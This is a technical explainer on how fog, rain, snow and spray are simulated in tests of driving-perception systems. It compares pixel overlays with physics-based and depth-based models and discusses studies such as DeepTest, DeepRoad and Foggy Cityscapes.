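# Simulating fog, rain and spray in tests of driving perception: image overlays and physics-based models

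## What a simulated weather test claims, and how fog and rain affect sensors

Driving perception is the part of an automated vehicle that uses sensor readings to identify what is on the road, such as cars, people and traffic lights, and how far away each one is. Most automated vehicles use some mix of cameras, radar and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. Fog, rain, snow and road spray interfere with these sensors, and developers want to know by how much before a vehicle encounters them in traffic. Waiting for real weather is slow, and testers can't control the density of real fog or the light and traffic that accompany it. They also usually lack a clear recording of the same scene for comparison. Testers therefore often take a clear recording and add the weather by computation.

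A typical test starts with a clear image of a road with some cars on it. A program adds fog, and the detector, a neural network that draws a box around each car, has to find the same cars again. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) ran a large version of this test on images from the driving simulator CARLA. They trained a detector on clear images only and scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed and false detections. The detector scored 0.692 on clear images and 0.561, 0.459 and 0.272 on the same scenes in light, moderate and dense fog, with 7,188 frames at each density. The dense-fog score may differ from what the detector would achieve on a real foggy motorway, and Panwar and colleagues advise checking any result from their data against real measurements.

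### The metamorphic test and its premise

Software engineers call this a metamorphic test. The tester runs the system on a source input, changes that input in a known way to get a follow-up input, runs the system again and checks whether a stated relation holds between the two outputs. For example, *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) notes that brightening an image slightly should hardly change a classifier's answer.

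This approach is attractive because nobody has to label the new image by hand. *DeepRoad* (2018) states the idea formally as p(f(i)) = g(p(i)), where p is the program, i is the input, f is the change to the input and g is the expected change to the output. For example, a tester can check a sine routine without a table of sines, because sin(−i) must equal −sin(i) for any i. If the routine breaks this rule, it has a bug.

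In a weather test, f adds the weather to the image and g usually leaves the expected output unchanged. *DeepTest* (2017), for instance, requires roughly the same steering angle in any weather. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lays rain, snow or fog over photographs of traffic lights and requires a detector to report the same lights in the same places and states. The mAP of the four detectors tested fell by 39.8% on the altered images, but that figure also includes images with simulated camera faults and with moved or recoloured traffic lights.

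A simulated weather test assumes that the altered image could have come from a real camera in real weather, but the score does not reflect whether this is true. If it is not, a failure shows how the detector handles an odd image and very little about how it handles fog. Ayerdi and colleagues treat images that would not occur in real operation as invalid inputs, because the network was not designed to handle them.

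Inspecting simulated images by eye does not establish whether they match real weather. Lu and colleagues checked their synthesized images by hand and judged 27.9% of them unnatural. These images had little effect on the detectors' performance, so Lu and colleagues conclude that testers do not need to remove them. But fog can look natural to a person and still be far too thin at 80 m, so the remaining images may still not match real weather. Automatic realism scores have a similar limitation. *TestifAI* (2026) uses Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how much the statistics of altered images differ from those of unaltered ones. The paper's examples include images with equal scores, of which some are still recognisable and others are not.

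A pass also needs careful interpretation, because a detector that misses the same pedestrian in both the clear and the foggy image satisfies the relation.

### Fog in a camera image

Judging the premise takes a little physics. A fog droplet deflects most of the light that strikes it (scattering) and absorbs a little. The two losses together are extinction, and the extinction coefficient α gives the rate, per metre, at which fog removes light from a beam. Many camera papers write it β, and meteorologists write σ. Each metre of uniform fog removes the same fraction of whatever light is left, so the share that survives a distance d, the transmission t, falls exponentially:

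t = exp(−αd)

Visibility turns α into a distance that people can picture. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) uses the meteorological optical range, which WMO's *Measurement of Visibility* defines as the length of path that reduces a beam to 5% of its original value. Call that length V and put it into the formula:

0.05 = exp(−αV), so V = ln(20)/α ≈ 3/α

Panwar and colleagues set α to 0.018, 0.030 and 0.060 per metre, which gives visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m at the conventional 5% contrast threshold. The physicist Koschmieder proposed in 1924 that an observer can just make out a contrast of 2%. With that threshold, the densest of these fogs would have a visibility of 65 m, so a visibility figure is hard to use without its threshold.

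Losing light is only half of what happens to the image. Droplets between the camera and the car also scatter daylight into the lens, which lays a pale veil over everything behind them. The standard image equation adds the two effects at each pixel:

I = J·t + A(1 − t)

Here I is a pixel's brightness in the foggy image, and J is its brightness in the clear image. A is the atmospheric light, the colour and brightness of fog so thick that nothing shows through it. The transmission t depends on d, the distance to whatever the pixel shows. It falls from near 1 close to the camera, where the pixel looks almost as it does in the clear image, to near 0 far away, where almost only A remains.

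In clear air, a dark car of brightness 40 differs from a road of brightness 100 by 60 levels. In the moderate fog, with A at 200, the transmission at 10 m is 0.74 and the difference shrinks to 44. At 50 m the transmission is 0.22, and the car comes out at 164 and the road at 178, which leaves the detector 13 or 14 levels of contrast. In the dense fog, the transmission at 100 m is 0.0025. Even a black car against a white wall would then differ from it by less than one step on a scale of 256, so an ordinary image could not show the car. Panwar and colleagues label vehicles out to 100 m at every density, though they note that dense fog makes the band from 50 to 100 m unresolvable. Part of the fall to 0.272 therefore comes from labelled cars that are not visible in the image.

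The equation derives from Koschmieder's contrast law, which, according to WMO, holds when the illumination is uniform along the whole path. Illumination is nearly uniform on an overcast day, but not when a headlamp shines into fog at night, and half of the FogDrive scenes take place at night.

### Lidar: the same fog, twice

A lidar sends a short laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after a time τ, the object is at a range R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from 50 m takes a third of a microsecond.

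The light crosses the fog on the way out and again on the way back, so the surviving share is exp(−2αR), the square of what a camera gets from the same distance. At the visibility distance a camera still receives 5% of an object's light. For the lidar that becomes 0.25%, on top of the loss that any echo suffers by spreading out. For an object at 50 m in the three FogDrive fogs, the formulas give:

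| Fog | α (per metre) | Visibility | Object's light reaching the camera | Laser light surviving the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.018 | about 165 m | 41% | 17% |
| Moderate | 0.030 | 100 m | 22% | 5% |
| Dense | 0.060 | 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

Droplets also reflect some laser light straight back to the sensor. This backscatter can register as a solid point in the air, and because the nearest droplets return the most light, the false points gather close to the sensor. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) reports a doughnut-shaped ring of them around a lidar in fog. In the simulation that Panwar and colleagues use, a false point replaces the real one wherever the fog's echo is stronger than the object's. Otherwise, the real point stays and only its intensity drops.

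Their simulated lidar records almost nothing beyond about 36 m in dense fog. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, cites measurements at the same visibility of 50 m in which no points appeared beyond 20 m. Different lidars and targets could explain the gap without the simulation being wrong, but the gap does show that visibility only loosely determines what a lidar will record. The fog could also account for some of the gap, since two fogs with the same visibility can have different mixes of droplet sizes. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) uses the droplet mix to calculate extinction and backscatter separately.

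### Droplets, drops, flakes and spray

Fog and rain both consist of water drops in air, but raindrops are much larger. Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (2023), in *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect*, put the average fog droplet at 10 µm (0.01 mm) across and the average raindrop at 1 mm. Raindrops reach at most about 6 mm before air resistance breaks them up, according to *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions*.

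Haider and colleagues' formulas give a rough count of the drops, assuming that each removes about twice the light falling on its cross-section (a good approximation for drops much wider than the wavelength). Their rain follows the Marshall–Palmer distribution, a standard curve for the number of drops of each diameter. At 10 mm per hour, a cubic metre of air then holds about 3,200 drops, about 250 of them wider than 1 mm. The dense fog above, made of 10 µm droplets, would need nearly 400 million per cubic metre. The rain contains about three times as much water as the fog, but its α is only 0.0016 per metre, roughly a fortieth of the fog's, because small droplets have far more surface area for the same amount of water. The 3/α rule gives a visibility of almost 2 km in this rain, though WMO advises more care with the rule in rain and snow than in fog.

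Uniform haze is a poor imitation of ordinary rain, because over 90% of the light from a car 50 m away still gets through the rain. Rain adds individual drops to the picture. By the fall-speed formula that Haider and colleagues use, a 1 mm drop falls at 3.8 m/s, so it travels nearly 4 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second and leaves a streak. Fog droplets hardly move, and no camera on a car can distinguish individual ones.

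Snowflakes are often larger than raindrops and irregular in shape. They fall much more slowly, at about a metre per second, and drift with the wind. They can block small parts of the view and create false points in lidar data.

Spray, the water that tyres throw up from a wet road, has no steady density, so a single α for the whole scene cannot describe it. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) describes how turbulence behind the vehicle, crosswind, gravity and air resistance all move the droplets. The airflow behind the vehicle is symmetrical when averaged over a long time, but the plume can be lopsided at the moment a camera frame or lidar sweep captures it.

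Particle size also explains why fog barely affects radar. Scattering depends on a droplet's size relative to the wavelength, given by the ratio πD/λ, where D is the droplet's diameter and λ is the wavelength. For a 10 µm droplet and a common lidar wavelength of 905 nm, the ratio is 35. Automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm, which makes the ratio 0.008, so the droplet removes almost nothing from the beam. Panwar and colleagues leave their radar data unchanged because simulated fog would add a fault that real radar does not have. Adding this radar to a detector that already used camera and lidar raised its mAP by only about 0.01, and the gain was no larger in dense fog than in light fog, though the radar faced only forwards.

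Rain affects radar more than fog does. A 1 mm drop has a ratio of about 0.8 at radar wavelengths, and *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* reports that intense rain produces false radar echoes at short range. Still, rain affected lidar significantly more than radar in the measurements in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*.

### From pixel arithmetic to sensor electronics

Simulations differ in how much of this they compute. An overlay computes the least, using only pixel values and no scene distance, optics or sensor model. Lu and colleagues use this kind of fog, which a software library adds to the photograph at "severity 2". That number does not specify a visibility in metres and is not comparable between tools. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared two programs that both offer "Gaussian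 blur" at severities 1 to 5 and found that the levels did not match.

Physics-based weather models need distances as input. The image equation uses the distance to the object in each pixel to fade a distant car more than a near one, and the factor exp(−2αR) does the same for lidar echoes. A simulator supplies exact distances, but for real recordings the tester has to measure or estimate them, and errors make the simulated fog too strong or too weak.

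Uniform fog can be simulated without modelling individual drops, but streaks and stray lidar points come from particular drops. Haider and colleagues therefore generate raindrops one at a time, drawing each diameter at random from the size distribution, and check whether each laser ray hits one. They also model how the sensor processes the returning light. The detector converts photons into a current, a circuit amplifies the current into a voltage, and a ranging algorithm selects the peak that it treats as an object. Depending on the electronics, an echo from a drop may become a false point or only raise the background noise, which can hide a dark object close to the sensor. In the second case, a model that turns every echo into a point would show a false obstacle when the real lidar would instead miss an object that is there.

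Weather also affects sensors by wetting them and their targets. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, ran radar, lidar and cameras outdoors for two years beside research-grade weather instruments. Wet sensor windows and wet targets complicated the results so much that the researchers found it problematic to name a severity of weather at which a sensor stops being trustworthy. A simulation that models only the air leaves out these effects, however detailed its treatment of the droplets.

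Finer models also need inputs that testers may not have. Haider and colleagues measured the drop sizes of real rain at a Japanese rain facility, and found that simulation and measurement matched well if the simulated rain had the same drop sizes. A tester who knows only that rain fell at 10 mm per hour has to assume the drop sizes, and that assumption affects both α and the number of false lidar points.

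## Pixel overlays: how they are made and what they get wrong

An overlay uses only pixel values, so it works on any photograph. Most overlays are a few lines of code, and a tester can read them to work out what will be wrong with the picture.

### Brightness, contrast and the uniform blend

The simplest overlay adds the same number to every pixel. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) brightened road images this way by 10 to 100 levels. Fog shrinks the difference in brightness between a car and the road, but adding a constant preserves it. For example, adding 100 changes a car of brightness 40 and a road of brightness 100 to 140 and 200, which are still 60 levels apart. Detail disappears only where the result would exceed the maximum of 255, so a white lane marking of 220 and a pale concrete road of 170 both become 255.

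Tian and colleagues changed the contrast by multiplying pixel values by 1.2 to 3.0, which raises it, whereas fog lowers it. A program can lower contrast by moving every pixel partway towards one grey. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, included this effect in ImageNet-C, a set of everyday photographs with 15 kinds of computed damage at five severities each. The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of their code. For full-size images, this copy keeps 40% of each pixel's difference from the image's average colour at severity 1 and 5% at severity 5.

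A blend towards grey is the image equation I = J·t + A(1 − t) with a single t for the whole picture. The form is right, but t no longer falls with distance. Suppose a tester matches the blend at 50 m to fog with a visibility of 100 m (α = 0.03). The transmission is then 0.22 everywhere. For the dark car on the lighter road, with A at 200, the result is:

| Distance to car | Correct transmission | Transmission in the blend | Correct contrast | Contrast in the blend | Visibility the blend implies |
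|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.74 | 0.22 | 44 levels | 13 levels | 20 m |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 0.22 | 13 levels | 13 levels | 100 m |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 0.22 | 3 levels | 13 levels | 200 m |

The last column gives the visibility in a real fog that would let 22% of the light through at each distance. That visibility is always twice the distance, so the near car is in fog ten times as dense as the far car's.

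If the detector misses the car at 10 m, the blend may be the cause, because real fog would leave more than three times as much contrast. The detector may also find the car at 100 m when it would miss it in real fog. The overall results can still look plausible because distant cars are small, so a detector will usually miss more of them than near ones regardless of the fog.

Changing t only moves the error to other distances. A blend that is correct at 10 m lets through 15 times too much light at 100 m. But a uniform blend works well when everything that matters is at about the same distance. Between 45 and 55 m, the blend in the table produces contrast within about 16% of the correct value.

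### The cloud texture in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C also has an effect called fog, which starts from a random cloud texture. The diamond-square algorithm generates the texture on a grid. It sets the middle of each square to the average of the corners plus a random amount, and fills in the midpoints of the sides in a similar way. Then it halves the spacing and repeats with smaller random amounts. The program rescales the finished texture P to run from 0 to 1 and combines it with the image. In yamle's copy, the formula is

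I = (J + cP) · m/(m + c)

where pixel values run from 0 to 1, m is the brightest value in the image and c depends on the severity. If the image contains some pure white, m is 1. Writing t for 1/(1 + c) then gives

I = J·t + P(1 − t)

This is the same uniform blend, with a random texture in place of the atmospheric light. For full-size images, c ranges from 1.5 to 3, so the transmission t falls from 0.40 to 0.25. At every severity, the whole scene therefore loses about as much contrast as a car 31 to 46 m away would in fog with 100 m visibility.

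The texture also introduces an error, because it varies the added light from place to place but leaves t the same, so a bright patch hides no more of the scene than a dark one. In real fog, a thicker patch both hides more and adds more light. Where P is near 0, the effect darkens the picture. A white van of brightness 0.9 drops to 0.36 there at severity 1, whereas daytime fog would shift it towards the fog's pale colour.

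The severity levels are also uneven. Levels 3 and 4 have the same c and differ only in how rough the texture is. At severity 1, a dusk image whose brightest pixel is 0.5 gets a t of 0.25, while a daylight image gets 0.40. For images of 32 pixels or less, yamle uses a smaller c, which gives a t of 0.83 at severity 1. *MNIST-C* (2019) applies a modified version of this fog to handwritten digits, which have no distance from the camera.

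### Weather filters in albumentations and imgaug

Many testers add weather with an image-processing library. Albumentations' *RandomFog* lays semi-transparent circles over the image, blends in a fog colour and blurs the result. According to Albumentations, the fog is usually densest in the centre of the frame and thins towards the edges. This can look right with a forward-facing camera, because the distant road is often near the centre, but the car directly ahead is there too and gets the thickest fog even at 10 m. The blur is also a problem, because it isn't part of the image equation and may be enough on its own to make a detector fail.

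By default, Albumentations applies the filter with a probability of 0.5, so about half of the images stay clear unless the tester changes it to 1. A tester could miss this, and the score averaged over all the images would then drop only about half as much as if every image were filtered.

A newer filter, Albumentations' *AtmosphericFog*, uses the scattering equation with a distance for every pixel. It is still an overlay, because it takes that distance from the pixel's position in the frame and not from the scene. Its "linear" mode treats the bottom of the frame as near and the top as far, so the roof of a lorry 10 m ahead gets more fog than its bumper.

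A linear ramp is wrong even for an empty, flat road. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the road surface appears 150 rows below the horizon at a distance of 10 m, 30 rows below at 50 m, and 15 rows below at 100 m. The correct transmission falls from 0.22 to 0.05 within the 15 rows just below the horizon, while a ramp spread over several hundred rows barely changes there.

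The other common library, imgaug, builds its weather effects from cloud layers. The tester can set a layer's intensity, transparency, sparsity and density, but not its distance. The source code still contains a developer's question about whether to add perspective to make the clouds look more distant.

The library's quick snow filter can make a road brighter than its lane markings. It multiplies the lightness of every pixel below a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. The documentation of imaug, a fork of the library, suggests thresholds between 100 and 255 and multipliers between 1 and 4. With a threshold of 150 and a multiplier of 2.5, a road of lightness 100 rises to 250 while its lane markings stay at 200. If a lane detector then misses the markings, the failure can't be attributed to snow.

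### Painted rain and snow

ImageNet-C contains snow but no rain. To make the snow, a program fills a layer with random values, enlarges it and deletes everything below a threshold, which leaves scattered specks. It then applies motion blur at a random angle to turn the specks into streaks, whitens the photograph a little and adds the streaks to it. Finer specks and a longer blur would give something that looks like rain.

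In yamle's copy, the program adds the streak layer twice, the second time rotated by 180 degrees, so every streak is repeated on the opposite side of the picture. The program also picks a random slant for each image, so in a video the snow would change direction from one frame to the next.

Albumentations draws rain as lines. Its *Functional transforms (augmentations.functional)* lists settings for the slant, length, width and colour of the drops, and two more that blur and darken the image. If a detector fails on such an image, the tester should run the blur, the darkening and the streaks separately, because darkening alone may cause the failure. In that case, the test has shown a weakness in poor light and nothing about rain.

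### DeepTest and its failure counts

In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three neural networks that had placed well in a self-driving competition. The networks predict a steering angle from camera images. The researchers made fog and rain by combining Photoshop filters, and cited two photo-editing tutorials, one on dramatic rain and one on mist.

Demanding exactly the same steering angle in every weather would have reported many harmless differences, so the researchers set a tolerance:

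(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × (network's mean squared error on clear images)

This rule needs a human label for each image, which a metamorphic test normally avoids. It also counts a failure when the network was already far off on the clear image and the fog changed nothing. And it allows a less accurate network larger errors. The main counts used a λ of 5. With the errors the paper lists, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch on a scale where 1 means 25°, Rambo may be wrong by 12.5° and Epoch by almost 18°.

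The test reported these failures:

| Effect | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |

The paper's tables give 741 for rain and 4,448 for fog. Its text swaps the two figures, evidently by mistake, since the counts for the three networks add up to the tables' totals.

Rambo accounts for 92% of the fog failures. Without it, rain causes more failures than fog (714 versus 336), reversing their ranking. The totals also depend heavily on the tolerance λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 cuts the fog count from 9,018 to 2,801 and the rain count from 6,133 to 63.

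DeepTest's counts for fog and rain also can't be compared with its counts for simpler effects such as brightness and blur. For the simpler effects, Tian and colleagues excluded any setting that raised the network's average error too much, because the correct steering angle might have changed. They did not apply this filter to fog and rain, reasoning that weather should not change the correct angle.

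The researchers then checked the reported failures by hand and found 34 false alarms for fog and 23 for rain, where the steering was actually safe. That rate is low, but the check covered only the steering, not whether the fog was realistic. Tian and colleagues warn that it may not be possible to reproduce the pictures exactly in reality, because of factors such as the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops.

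They also retrained Epoch on some of the altered images, and its error on the remaining foggy ones fell from 0.18 to 0.10. The same filters produced both the training and test images, so the gain may not extend to real fog. Training on pixel operations can even reduce accuracy. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained traffic-sign classifiers on mixtures of general-purpose image changes. In the heaviest simulated rain, these classifiers were 29.7% accurate, compared with 57.9% for classifiers trained only on clear images.

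### DeepRoad's learned weather

*DeepRoad*, which appeared within a year of DeepTest, criticized DeepTest's images of fog and rain. It said the fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke and the rain like a group of lines, whereas a camera in real rain tends to get wet and produce a blurred image.

DeepRoad learned weather effects from video using UNIT, a system that converts images from one style to another without needing matched pairs. UNIT compresses a clear frame into a code that clear and rainy images share, and a generator turns the code into a rainy image. During training, another network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realism. The training data included 1,000 YouTube frames of hard rain and 1,000 of heavy snow.

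The test compared each network's steering on the clear and altered frames directly and counted every change larger than a set bound:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

As in DeepTest, one network, here Autumn, accounts for most of the failures. Its number of failures in rain is the same at all four steering bounds in the paper (10°, 20°, 30° and 40°), so every rain image that changed its steering by more than 10° changed it by more than 40°. Ordinary difficulty with rain should produce some changes between 10° and 40°, so a tester who saw this pattern should check for a fault in the test set-up before blaming the network.

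One possible explanation is the way the networks process video. Autumn uses optical flow, the apparent movement of the scene between frames, and Rambo uses the differences between three consecutive frames. DeepRoad converts each frame separately, so invented details can change from one frame to the next and look like motion. DeepTest's fog could have had the same effect on Rambo if its pattern varied between frames. Neither paper tests this, but with an overlay, a tester can do so by keeping the random pattern fixed across frames and counting the failures again.

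Learned images look better, but the intensity of their weather is not measured. DeepRoad's method doesn't set the visibility or the rainfall rate, so its "hard rain" is whatever rain the training videos showed. The generator can also alter the scene, and if it changes a car or a bend in the road, a test that expects the same answer for the original and generated images is invalid.

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compares two image libraries, imgaug and albumentations, with four generative image editors. Each tool added weather to 40 clear road images, and three AI models judged whether each result looked real and kept the scene intact. The models accepted 62% of imgaug's fog images and 64% of those from albumentations, but only 3% to 19% of the two libraries' rain and snow images. They accepted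 95% of the best generative editor's images across all conditions, including night.

Unrealistic appearance alone accounted for 97.5% of the rejections for imgaug, while most rejections for the OpenAI and Alibaba editors concerned changes to the scene. The judges disagreed a good deal and no people checked their decisions, so Ruck and colleagues recommend using the scores only to rank methods. As with any check by eye, the 64% is weak evidence about errors such as the one in the uniform blend.

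### Failures that overlays invent or hide

This table lists failures for a tester to check. They follow from how each overlay works, and no experiment has measured how often they occur.

| Overlay | Failure it can invent | Failure it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | Losing lane markings or white vehicles where pixels reach 255 | Missing objects that have low contrast in fog |
| Uniform blend | Missing near objects | Missing distant objects |
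| ImageNet-C cloud texture | Reacting to the edges of clouds, or missing pale objects in dark patches | Missing objects beyond about 50 m in fog of 100 m visibility |
| Circles with blur | Missing a near car in the centre, or small objects lost to the blur | Missing distant objects near the edge of the frame |
| Distance from pixel position | Missing tall vehicles close ahead | Missing distant cars just below the horizon |
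| Painted streaks | Mistaking streaks for poles or markings, or reacting to flicker in video | Errors caused by reflections on a wet road or water on the lens |
| Learned images | Giving a different answer because the scene has changed | Errors in weather heavier than the training video |

### When an overlay is enough

Overlays take little compute and need no distance data, so a tester can apply them to old recordings, single photographs and footage from cameras without lidar. They also rarely change what is in the scene, so the expected output is easier to justify than it is for a generated image. A uniform blend has so few parameters that verification software can cover a whole range of haze levels at once.

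Overlays suit comparisons in which the exact weather doesn't matter. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to rank image classifiers. They add up a classifier's errors over the five severities and divide by those of AlexNet, an older network. The later ResNet-50 scored 66% on fog, so it made about two-thirds as many errors as AlexNet on the same pictures. This score compares the two networks fairly, but it doesn't show the visibility at which either becomes unsafe. Developers can similarly use an overlay to check that a new version of a detector copes with low contrast as well as the old one did. Only real recordings can show whether such rankings hold in real weather.

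Such comparisons depend on everyone using the same images, which a library's name and settings don't guarantee. In February 2025 a user of albumentations, huuquan1994 (2025), reported that the fog filter produced different images in versions 1.4.6 and 2.0.4. A maintainer restored the earlier algorithm, but the user found that the results still didn't match and that higher settings produced visible circles. Testers should record the library version and random seed, or save the altered images, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did.

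## Adding fog to a camera image using scene distance

If a tester knows the distance d to the scene at each pixel of a photograph, each pixel can have its own transmission, t = exp(−αd), in the image equation I = J·t + A(1 − t). The tester obtains these distances, chooses a visibility, estimates the atmospheric light A, blends it with the photograph, and inspects the result.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) used this procedure in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* to make Foggy Cityscapes, a foggy version of the large Cityscapes collection of European street photographs. Later work on simulated fog often starts from their method.

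### A distance for every pixel

For real photographs, testers can get distances from a second camera, a lidar, or a neural network that estimates distance from a single image.

With two cameras side by side, a near object shifts more between the two pictures than a far one. An object's distance is Bf divided by its shift, where B is the gap between the cameras and f is the focal length in pixels. The Cityscapes cameras are 22 cm apart. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object at 10 m shifts by 44 pixels and one at 100 m by 4.4. A matching error of half a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 10 cm for the near object and about 11 m for the far one.

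The Cityscapes distances also contained large holes and gross errors, which Sakaridis and colleagues repaired before adding fog. They discarded pixels whose colour didn't match in the two pictures. Then they divided each photograph into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and fitted a plane through the remaining distances in each patch. For patches with too few good pixels, they used the plane from a nearby patch of similar colour. Finally, they smoothed the transmission map with a filter that follows the edges in the photograph.

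In *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene* (2018), the same group reported that the filter had let colour patterns leak into the transmission map. A dark poster on a pale wall, for example, could get a different amount of fog from the wall around it. Their newer filter also uses the labelled outlines of objects, which keeps the fog's edge sharp where a near car overlaps a distant building. The group released the images made with this filter as Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, described in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene* (2019). Testers should record which version they use.

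Sakaridis and colleagues also tested whether the original repair improved a network's results. They took a network that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on, trained it further on simulated fog, and tested it on 101 real foggy photographs. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the correct ones. The network scored 34.9% before the extra training and 37.8% after training on fog made with the full repair. It scored 36.2% when the fog was made with a simpler repair, which filled the holes by copying the nearest valid distance and left out the final filter. With another training schedule, the full repair again scored highest, but every version scored below 34.9%, so the choice of schedule affected the score more than the repair did.

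Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, compared the other two sources of distance for Clear2Fog, their program for adding fog to camera and lidar data. Marigold-DC fills the gaps between lidar points, and Depth Pro works from the photograph alone. They tested both on KITTI, a set of driving recordings with lidar:

| Measure | Lidar completion (Marigold-DC) | Single image (Depth Pro) |
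|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error within 120 m | 1.89 m | 3.92 m |
| Pixels within 25% of the true distance | 97% | 81% |
| Time per image | 25.7 s | 1.1 s |
| Distance assigned to the sky in an example from another dataset | 40–50 m | 2,224–10,000 m |

Lidar completion scores higher on accuracy, but Mohamed and Huang chose the single-image method, largely because of the sky. A lidar gets no echo from the sky, so the accuracy test contains no sky pixels, and wrong distance estimates there don't affect the score.

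That guess has a large effect on the fogged picture. At a visibility of 100 m, t is 0.30 at 40 m and 0.22 at 50 m, so the sky keeps 22% to 30% of its own colour when it should keep almost none. Suppose the sky has red, green and blue values of 120, 170 and 240, and the atmospheric light is 200 in all three. With the sky at 40 m, the result is 176, 191 and 212, which is still clearly blue. A lorry on the skyline 150 m away has a t of only 0.01 and turns an even grey. A detector could then find the lorry by its outline against the blue sky, when real fog would hide it.

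The single-image method's larger distance error does less harm. A 4 m error in the estimated distance to a car at 50 m changes t from 0.22 to 0.20 or 0.25. In the earlier example, this changes the contrast between the dark car and the lighter road from 13 levels to 12 or 15. A tester with lidar could combine the methods by using lidar completion for the road and its traffic and setting t to zero wherever a segmentation network finds sky.

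However, an average error can hide larger errors in parts of an image. Mohamed and Huang found that distances estimated from a single image were occasionally wrong around transparent surfaces and fine detail, which put the wrong amount of fog there.

Errors of scale are harder to notice. The equation contains only the product αd, so distances that are all 20% too long have the same effect as fog that is 20% denser. The picture looks normal, but fog labelled as having 100 m visibility actually has 83 m. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, took this risk when they added fog to photographs from Waymo's cars, because their distances came from a network developed on Cityscapes, which used different cameras. Comparing such estimates with lidar readings at a few dozen points would reveal an error of scale.

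The meaning of "depth" can also cause trouble. According to *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019), depth maps commonly give the distance from the image plane, measured straight ahead. Light from the side of the picture travels further than that. For a pixel x columns and y rows from the optical centre, the length of the path is

d = z · √(1 + (x² + y²)/f²)

where z is the depth. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 1,000 columns from the centre is 41% further away than its depth. At a depth of 50 m and a visibility of 100 m, the correct t is 0.12, but a program that uses the depth directly gets 0.22. The fog then thins towards the sides of the picture, where pedestrians and crossing traffic first appear.

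### Choosing a visibility

Once the distances are in metres, the tester picks a visibility V and sets α to 3/V. By definition, fog reduces visibility to less than 1 km, so α must be at least 0.003 per metre.

Names such as "light" and "dense" are no substitute for a number. A visibility of 100 m is light fog to Chaar and Weidl, moderate fog to Panwar and colleagues, and dense fog to Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*. The ranges differ just as much:

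| Source | Thinnest fog | Densest fog |
|---|---|---|
| Sakaridis and colleagues, public dataset | 600 m | 150 m |
| Priyadershi and Frtunikj, as stated | 500 m ("light haze") | 100 m ("dense fog") |
| Mohamed and Huang, mixed training set | 300 m | 50 m |
| Panwar and colleagues | 165 m ("light") | 50 m ("dense") |
| Chaar and Weidl | 100 m ("light") | 25 m ("very heavy") |

Sakaridis and colleagues also made versions with visibility of 100 m and 50 m, but their dataset page offers only 600, 300 and 150 m. A detector that copes with the densest public version has therefore not been tested in even the fog that Chaar and Weidl call light.

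The visibility also sets the distance at which objects vanish from the image, as some labelled cars did in FogDrive's dense fog. In an ordinary image, objects vanish where t falls below 1/255, at about 1.85 times the visibility. That distance is about 185 m when the visibility is 100 m and 46 m when it is 25 m.

Chaar and Weidl scored detectors on objects up to 100 m away at every fog density. Their detector trained on clear images found 36% of the labelled objects in clear weather, 28% in the 100 m fog and 8% in the 25 m fog. A detector trained on the 25 m fog found 23% in that fog. Neither detector could have detected a car beyond 46 m in the 25 m fog, so their scores there reflect both real weaknesses and objects that are no longer visible in the image. A tester can separate the two by reporting results for each distance range.

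### Estimating the atmospheric light

An error in the atmospheric light A does not change the contrast between a car and the road beside it, because both receive the same amount of added light. It does change how an object stands out against the fog behind it. If that background is far away, its brightness is close to A, and the difference is

I − A = t(J − A)

An object as bright as the fog therefore has no contrast with it at any distance. For a white van of brightness 220 and a dark car of brightness 40, both 30 m away in a fog of 100 m, the equation gives:

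| Atmospheric light | White van against the fog | Dark car against the fog |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | 23 levels lighter | 50 levels darker |
| 218 | 1 level lighter | 72 levels darker |
| 255 | 14 levels darker | 87 levels darker |

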